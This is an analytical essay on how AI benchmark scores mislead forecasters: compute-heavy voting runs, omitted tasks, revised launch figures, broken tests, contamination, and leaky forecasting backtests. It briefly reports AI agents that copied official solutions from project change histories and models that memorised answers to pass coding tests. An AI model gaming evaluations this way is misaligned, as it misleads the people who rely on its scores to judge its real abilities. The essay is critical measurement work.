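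In February 2025 xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME'25. Grok 3's top score came from a vote over 64 answers, but xAI left out the equivalent score for o3-mini-high. On single attempts, Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini-high. An xAI co-founder defended the chart by saying that OpenAI had published similar ones, although those had compared OpenAI's own models with one another.

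### Paying for a higher score

The most expensive of these early examples was a December 2024 preview of OpenAI's o3, tested on ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark of visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished tasks with six samples per task, at a retail cost of $2,680. A second run used 1,024 samples per task and 172 times as much compute. It scored 87.5%, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. At the same price per unit of compute, it would have cost about $460,000.

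The o3 that customers received did worse, scoring 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort when ARC Prize tested it in April 2025. OpenAI said the released model was different from the preview and had been tuned for everyday products. For a forecast of what the public o3 could do at that setting, the level discount on the preview's 75.7% was about 23 points. But the preview was a good sign of what later models would do. By July 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-5.6 at 97.5% on the same benchmark.

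Publishing a curve of scores against costs can help avoid such confusion. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task and connects each model's results at different reasoning levels. The curves typically flatten as thinking time increases.

The o3 preview gives a rough idea of how much scores rise with compute. Multiplying compute by 172, or about 7.4 doublings, raised its score by 11.8 points, which is about 1.6 points per doubling. Suppose a rival model improved at a similar rate and trailed by five points while using a tenth of the compute. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so the rival would roughly draw level with equal compute. The reported lead would then be almost no evidence of which model was better. The estimated rate is imprecise because it comes from only two runs on 100 tasks, and it may not hold for other models or benchmarks.

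A model can set a record without extra compute. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Longer thinking can't explain Astra's lead, so a forecaster has no reason to discount it for time.

Reasoning effort doesn't reliably indicate cost. In the standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort scored highest of the six and cost the least, probably because a model that plans well needs fewer moves, and each move costs money. Forecasters therefore need the actual cost of each run. Even that can mislead when compared over time, because ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices, which a company can change without changing the computation.

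Cost also matters for forecasting when AI will replace paid work. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### How far official and independent scores differ

ARC-AGI-3 provides two scores for each of a few models, one with the provider's memory features and one in the neutral harness.

| Model | With provider's features | Standard harness | Difference |
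|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% | 16.5 |

(Fable 5.2's score with provider features is the unlabelled one from ARC Prize's list.) The differences average 33 points and all go in the same direction. They show how far a score from an outside test can fall below one from a company's preferred setup when a task takes many moves and memory matters. They don't measure how much companies exaggerate, because ARC Prize publishes the higher scores too.

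For short exam questions, the difference can be close to zero, as it mostly was in Epoch AI's runs on GPQA, because the model answers each question separately and has nothing to remember. An average across short exams and long agent tasks would mainly reflect how many of each were in the sample. A forecaster does better to start near zero for a short exam, and to allow for a gap of tens of points on a long agent task until someone has tested the model in a suitable harness.

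Official scores can also change without any outside test. TNW, drawing on reporting by *Fortune*, describes five changes OpenAI made to its Astra announcement after publication. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. With Astra at 97.6%, its lead would have gone from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6. Sol's score on a test of exploiting recent software flaws rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure used a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

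Not all the changes favoured Astra, and two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford are harsher, and describe re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves as "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI says scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggests companies state what changed whenever they revise a score.

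## Which questions were asked and how they were graded

Two testers who use the same harness and budget can still report different scores for the same model. They may have left out different questions, or their graders may have accepted different answers.

### Missing tasks

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a record 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains that the score omits 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions didn't pass reliably on the company's infrastructure. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, a score that covered all 500 tasks according to *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025).

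A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means about 357.3 repairs (presumably an average over several runs, since it isn't a whole number). If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set would have been 357.3 ÷ 500, or 71.5%. If it had solved them all, its score would have been 380.3 ÷ 500, or 76.1%. Claude scored 74.5%, so GPT-5's reported 0.4-point lead could have been anything from a 1.6-point lead to a 3-point deficit on the full set. GPT-5 needed to solve about 15 of the 23 to match Claude.

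GPT-5's reported lead over Claude probably didn't hold on the full 500 tasks. The next month, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* confirmed that the launch score had used 477 tasks and said the company now reported on all 500. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's score in that announcement as 72.8%. The level discount on the original 74.9% was therefore about 2 points, and Claude was ahead by 1.7. The comparison discount comes to 525%, which is not useful because the reported lead was only 0.4 points. The standard error of such a lead is about two points, so neither announcement showed which model was better.

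The missing tasks may not explain the whole drop. If they did, GPT-5 would have solved only about 7 of the 23, a far lower rate than on the other tasks. Variation between runs or a change in the harness could have contributed.

Leaving out a few tasks usually matters less than this. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, and calculates in *SWE-bench Verified* that dropping them would move GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solved every other task and none of these, but leaderboard runs had already solved 11 of the 16. When a tester omits a few tasks for technical reasons, a forecaster can keep the same estimate and use the largest possible effect to widen the range around it. OpenAI also published the names of the 23 tasks it left out, so anyone with a rival model's task-by-task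 results can rescore that model on the same 477.

A trend line can combine scores from different task sets without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the record as rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The 74.9% matches GPT-5's score on 477 tasks. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* attributes the 80.9% to Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic had been reporting on all 500 tasks. GPT-5 later scored 72.8% on the full set, and starting from that score would make the rise 8.1 points instead of 6. But Claude Opus 4.1 had a higher full-set score of 74.5%, which makes the rise in the record 6.4 points. The mismatch therefore barely affects a chart of the record, though it would matter for a chart of OpenAI's own progress.

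How testers choose a subset can matter more than its size. MATH-500 contains 500 of the 5,000 test questions in an older benchmark called MATH. OpenAI researchers picked them at random in 2023 and set them aside for testing so that they could train on the other 4,500. Random selection adds noise but doesn't favour any model. For a model that scores 90%, the standard error relative to all 5,000 questions is about 1.3 points. But a model trained on those 4,500 questions can't be fairly scored on the full MATH test, because its training data included most of the answers.

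Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions, and about 14% of them include an image. Models that can't process images take a text-only version that skips those questions, so it isn't a random subset of the exam. A model that scored 25% on the text questions would score between 21.5% and 35.5% on the whole exam, depending on how it did on the image questions. Results from models that have taken both parts can narrow that range. If those models typically score five points lower on the image questions than on the text questions, the text-only score is only 0.7 points too high. The exam has also changed. OpenAI notes that its GPT-5 figures differ slightly from those in an earlier post because the earlier runs used an older version of the exam.

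### o3 on FrontierMath

A much larger gap appeared on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, it said the model had solved more than 25% of the problems. Most rivals scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. In April 2025, two days after o3's public release, Epoch AI reported that it scored about 10%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes several explanations from Epoch AI for o3's lower score. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more test-time compute. It might also have used different problems, since the November 2024 version of FrontierMath had 180 and Epoch AI's February 2025 version had 290. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* confirms that the public o3 was also a different model from the preview.

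If the later version kept the 180 older problems, adding 110 new ones can't alone explain the gap between 25% and 10%. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems solves 45, so it would score 15.5% (45 ÷ 290) even if it failed all the new ones. Luck alone can't explain the gap either, because a score of 10% on 290 problems has a standard error of 1.8 points.

In August 2025 OpenAI gave the released o3 a score of 15.8%, with a Python tool, so about 9 of the 15 missing points lie between OpenAI's own two results. Much of that drop probably came from the change of model and from compute, because Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had tied the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings". The other 6 points separate OpenAI's and Epoch AI's tests of the public model, and could come from the harness,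 the problems or chance. For someone who wanted to know what the public o3 could do, the level discount on the 25% was about 9 points under OpenAI's conditions and 15 under Epoch AI's.

OpenAI's December results, as published, also included a lower-bound score, which BusinessGhana says matched what Epoch AI measured, but most people repeated the higher score.

The case also raised suspicions of contamination, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. This access is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. The best check would be to compare a model's score on the holdout set with its score on the rest.

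The 25% was also a good guide to later scores. GPT-5 scored 26.3% in the same August 2025 table, eight months after the preview. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was reporting 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

The answer key has also changed since 2024. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version in June 2026 corrected 123 problems in the three lower tiers and 12 in the hardest tier, and removed another 12. Suppose 40 of the roughly 300 lower-tier problems had wrong answers in the old key. A perfect model would then have lost about 13 points, while a model with a true score of 10% would have lost about one. Errors in an answer key therefore lower the scores of later, stronger models far more than those of earlier ones.

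### Tests that reject good code and models that remember the answer

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found both kinds of error, wrong grading and contamination. Each task in the benchmark comes from a real fix to one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and its fix must pass hidden tests. The original programmers wrote many of those tests to check their own fix, so the tests may require details that the description doesn't mention.

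OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

| Flaw | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they insist on one way of writing the repair | 49 | The tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, a name missing from the description |
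| Tests too wide: they check for things nobody asked for | 26 | The original repair fixed three faults, and the description covers one of them |
| Other | 7 | |

OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI estimated earlier. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since models seldom fail those.

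Flawed tests of these kinds lower scores. If an honest solver could never pass the 82 tasks, it could score at most 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%, so a forecaster might have concluded that models had nearly reached the benchmark's limit and that their slow recent gains were weak evidence of their ability.

But OpenAI also found contamination, which raises scores. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't call for. The model's private reasoning included the detail that the project had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

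To test whether other models had memorized similar material, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three of them about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 could see the reference fix (the original programmers' repair), and a separate model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models recalled some fixes. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that one repair had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced the task's description and the changed line.

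These examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figure. It also had a commercial reason to retire the benchmark, because a competitor held the record, but it published evidence against its own model too.

The two distortions can cancel out within a single task. Suppose a model can write a sound repair, but the tests also require a specific function name. If the model passes only because it remembers that name, its score moves closer to what a fair test would have given it. On a task with fair tests, the same kind of memory inflates the score. If GPT-5.2 passed all 31 near-impossible tasks from memory, the amount to subtract from its score ranges from zero, if fair tests would have accepted all 31 repairs, to 6.2 points, if they would have rejected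 them all.

Later scores exceeded the supposed ceiling of 84%. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* lists results of 87.6% and 93.9%, so a forecaster who had capped the benchmark at that level would have been about ten points below the higher score. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed about 30 of them, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found flawed. It may have remembered what the tests required or worked it out from the habits of each project's programmers. Or some of the tasks may have been fairer than the reviewers thought.

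### The same trouble in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's February audit recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety was adopting it too, and announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would track the benchmark, with every model run in the same setup.

A critical post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, appeared on the forum LessWrong the next day. Its author used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was lenient tests, some of which barely checked the requested feature. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. Another task used tests copied from a time when the project had a bug, so a correct solution would fail.

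In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to each project's code investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed all 286. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

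The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 80.3% has failed only about 144 tasks, so by the engineers' count it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those have lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Some of the others may be hard but not impossible to pass. The broken tasks therefore don't mean that scores were 30 points too low.

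The net direction of the error depends on how often each kind of mistake happens. The company Datacurve audited the benchmark's grader and reports 8% false positives (bad repairs that passed) and 25% false negatives (good repairs that failed). VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* describes this as wrong verdicts in about a third of the trials, which suggests that both figures are shares of all attempts. A reported 60% would then correspond to 60 − 8 + 25, or 77%. If the figures are instead shares of the bad and the good repairs, the corrected score is

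(60% − 8%) ÷ (1 − 0.08 − 0.25) = 78%

Either way, the level discount would be about −17 points. But Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and these rates may not hold for other models. If the grader rejected a quarter of all good repairs, no model could have scored above 75%.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the official solution from the project's history of changes. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting everything recorded after the fault was reported and cutting off network access.

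The ranking in Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index changed when DeepSWE replaced SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. A uniform setup can't correct for broken tasks, because they may hurt one model more than another. Artificial Analysis soon dropped DeepSWE too. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists three other tests, so the index's scores from early and late 2026 don't measure the same thing.

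### New questions for old tests

Audits can find faulty questions and answers that models have memorized, but they can't easily measure how much scores are inflated as a result. Researchers can measure that by writing new questions for an old benchmark.

In 2019, Recht and co-authors built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, following the original procedure for gathering and labelling images as closely as they could. Existing image classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original. The obvious cause seemed to be that researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the original test set.

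The pattern of the results didn't fit that explanation. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a gain of one point on the old test went with a gain of slightly more than one on the new. If developers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, and gains on the old test should have shrunk on the new one. Recht and co-authors concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

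In 2020, Engstrom and co-authors accounted for all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop by correcting for a bias in how the new pictures were selected. Recht and co-authors had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets by measuring what share of human annotators agreed that each picture showed the labelled object. With only a few annotators per picture, some new pictures seemed clearer than they really were, and those were more likely to get into the new set, which is another case of the winner's curse.

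A forecaster who used the 2019 drop to discount absolute ImageNet scores would have cut them by about three times as much as needed. Comparisons between models needed almost no discount under either analysis.

Language models may be different, because they train on much of the public internet, including any test questions posted there. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI published GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that people wrote without help from AI, in the style of GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. The researchers matched the two sets on how many steps each solution took and how often people got the answer right. They kept most of the new problems private so that nobody could train on them.

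In the first version of the paper, the worst-affected models scored up to 13 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. A revision later in 2024 reduced that figure to 8. Some families of smaller open-weight models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that could more readily reproduce GSM8K's questions tended to drop more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause, though the relationship was loose. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen.

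Later in 2024, researchers at Apple ran a simpler version of the same check by changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Several small models again lost more accuracy than the leading ones. For this kind of test, the level discount was close to zero for the best models and several points for some small ones. This difference matters most when a small model appears to have caught up with a large one.

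Contamination could still be heavier on other benchmarks. School mathematics problems are short and there are millions of similar ones, so memorizing a particular problem helps a capable model little. But on SWE-bench, memorizing the name of a function that the task description doesn't mention can determine whether a model passes.

### Predicting events that had already happened

Another kind of leak affects claims that AI can forecast as well as people. The cleanest test is to ask a model about events that haven't happened yet, but the outcomes may not be known for months or years. So researchers often use a backtest, in which the model answers questions about past events as if it didn't know how they turned out.

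Four papers in 2024 reported AI systems that rivalled or beat human forecasters. The boldest, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* by Phan and co-authors, described a system made from two GPT-4o prompts and a basic search tool. In September 2024, FutureSearch published a reply to all four. The company sells AI forecasting and says simple superhuman systems would make much of its work obsolete.

Most of its objections concern scoring. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Schoenegger and co-authors had concluded that a group of language models was as good as a human crowd, based on 31 questions and a rule that treated any two scores within 0.081 as equivalent. The crowd had scored 0.19, so by that rule it was also equivalent to always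 answering 50%.

FutureSearch thought the paper by Halawi and co-authors was the best of the four. Their system scored 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149 (lower is better). In the abstract they say that the system "nears" the crowd, but elsewhere they treat a difference of more than 0.02 as large, so by their own standard the crowd was well ahead. FutureSearch reports that Phan and co-authors' result didn't seem to hold on another set of questions, that later information had leaked into the test, and that their system beat the crowd only after adjustments that weren't made to the crowd's forecasts.

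Leaks of this kind are hard to stop. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that search engines limited to earlier dates still returned later information. A search limited to January through September 2024 returned a page that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only with the pandemic. The model's training data may also include events after its stated cutoff date.

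The choice of questions can give away answers too. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a model has evidence that it is being backtested in 2025, it can infer that the answer is no, because a yes couldn't have been settled yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and co-authors' dataset, and at least 10% of those in another, had resolved early in a similar way. In a third dataset, made from news articles, even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts.

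Leaks at the first two rates are too rare to make a forecaster look superhuman. Perfect answers to the leaked questions would improve a Brier score of 0.18 by only 0.007 if 3.8% of questions were leaked, and by 0.018 if 10% were. The crowd's lead over Halawi and co-authors' system was 0.03, and removing such leaks could only widen it. Leaks through search could improve scores much more, because they can affect any question.

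A model can also match the crowd by copying its forecasts. Many test questions come from public forecasting sites, where a model may find the crowd's probability. A model that did this would be useful, but its accuracy wouldn't show that AI could replace the forecasters.

These criticisms are reasons to distrust particular results, but they don't show that AI forecasts badly. In 2024 FutureSearch already believed that AI systems could beat experienced human forecasters, though probably not the top 2% or the crowd. That judgement is two years old and doesn't cover current models. Testing AI on questions whose answers nobody yet knows would settle how well it forecasts and avoid most of these problems.

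### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainer

Even a fair test with no leaks may pass work that people would reject. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written code fixes that had already been graded by SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

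Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI repairs covering 95 tasks. The repairs came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, and were not told who or what had written each repair. They accepted each one or requested changes, and gave their reasons.

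The maintainers accepted 68% of the human repairs, although the projects had originally accepted all of them. METR treated this rate as a measure of how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were, and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's repairs, its adjusted score would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

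METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure. That figure is based on 47 repairs, so its standard error is about 7 points, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. An acceptance rate of 34% would then adjust to between 42% and 62%. This makes the size of the gap less certain, but only a much larger error would remove it.

Some rejected repairs failed to fix the bug or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its repairs, because many of the additional repairs that passed had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so comparisons between companies also depend on whether tests or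 maintainers grade the repairs.

These findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found many tests that reject good code. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected repair in only one task. But OpenAI had looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, and a repair can be wrong even when the task's tests are unfair. With so few tasks, METR's result is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The tests in SWE-bench Verified could easily reject some sound repairs on hard tasks and, on easier tasks, accept many that a maintainer would send back.

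METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the benchmark score. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, which METR calls weak evidence. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had held the record, and it reversed in one of the three projects. We would also expect the acceptance rate to rise by fewer points even if the models' code quality didn't change. If maintainers always accept half of the repairs that pass, a benchmark score that doubles from 30% to 60% also doubles the acceptance rate, but only from 15% to 30%, which is half as many points.

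METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise a repair after a maintainer's comments. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But METR made the grading more lenient by telling maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a programmer to supply.

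The benchmark score correctly measures how many repairs passed the tests, so the 24 points matter to a forecaster only when using that score to estimate useful work. They apply to unrevised repairs by models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may write code that maintainers like better, and maintainers' standards may change as AI agents write and review more of the code in their projects.

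## How past forecasts of AI results turned out

In most of the scored forecasts, AI models did better than predicted. If forecasters as a group had trusted AI claims too much, their predictions would have been too high. This track record is a more direct check of whether they were too trusting than evidence of flawed tests and leaked answers, which can push a score in either direction.

### The 2025 survey

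The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 that asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the 421 responses. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
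|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 that of a human expert's solution.)

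On average, the four percentage forecasts were about 6.5 points too low. Some respondents gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges contained it. Respondents did worse at forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

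The FrontierMath forecast came very close to the actual result of 40.7% partly by accident, because early and late respondents erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best reported score from 2% to 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked respondents who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The early group's median was about 30 points too low, at roughly 11%, which o3 passed before the end of 2024. The later group's median was about 10 points too high, at roughly 51%.

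The later group had also started from too high a number for the question. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 never scored above 18.7%. For a forecaster who expected a gain of 27 points, discounting the headline figure to 18.7% would have lowered the prediction from 51% to 46% and halved the error.

Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) did not count o3's 71.7% because it was the best of five attempts, and a working engineer can't use the hidden tests to pick the best one. The highest score they accepted in December 2024 was 62%. The median forecast was 88%, 16 points above o3's score, and the outcome was about 81%. Adding the same 16 points to 62% would have given 78%, about three points too low. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, made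 a similar mistake. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario had the record rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%.

The survey gave the Cybench record as 35%, although a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the forecast gain of 27 points to 45% would still give only 72%, ten points below the actual result of 82%. Epoch AI thinks many respondents expected companies not to publish high hacking scores. The 82% came from Anthropic, whose model solved 32 of the 39 tasks it was given, as noted on Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Cybench has one more task, which would make the score either 80% or 82.5%.

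Missing tasks matter more on RE-Bench, where the 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on five of the seven tasks. Its full score would have been 0.95 if it had averaged 0.5 on the other two, and 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, but nobody had tested them. The OSWorld result is also hard to interpret, because a July update changed most of the benchmark's tasks. These outcomes show that the forecasts were roughly right, but not that a forecast of 1.1 was better than one of 1.0 or 1.2.

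### Earlier forecasts were mostly too low

*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews forecasts on four benchmarks that Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The record on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it was 50.3% on that day. They expected 57.1% on the MMLU exam, and the record was 67.5%. Both results were far above what they had thought likely. The forecasters were slightly too optimistic about only one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately altered pictures.

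The record on MATH at the deadline was 50.3%, set by Minerva, a model Google published that same day. If Google had published it a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. The forecasters would still have underestimated what the technology could do by just as much.

Some forecasters adjusted. Steinhardt made his own predictions for June 2023, and the results (69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU) fell near the middle of his ranges. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasts were again much too low on MMLU.

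The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
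|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

But the participants were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found a similar mix of errors within AI. Across 69 resolved questions, the Metaculus crowd had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing hardware and the number of research papers. Across all the questions together, the forecasts showed no sign of bias.

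### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Digest repeated its survey in January 2026, but its questions don't resolve until the end of the year. AI results have already passed several other forecasts. The median expert surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on hard problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

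The panel's forecasts in spring 2026 were closer, but they may still prove too low. METR measures the longest software task a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the task would take a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

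In January 2026, Cotra predicted which tasks AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In August she scored her predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models, and judged that the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected. Progress was furthest ahead in mathematics, where several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad. That required solving its hardest problem, an outcome she had given an 80% chance. But no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

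One of her numerical forecasts supports that estimate. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a gain of 20 points instead of 15. Yet she had been too optimistic about most benchmarks in 2025, and lowering her 2026 forecasts to correct for that would have made them worse.

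### Forecasting the headline or the ability

Nearly all of these questions were about reported records. Steinhardt's, for example, resolved on the highest score that anyone had "credibly claimed" by the deadline. The correct forecast for such a question therefore includes any exaggeration that its resolvers will accept.

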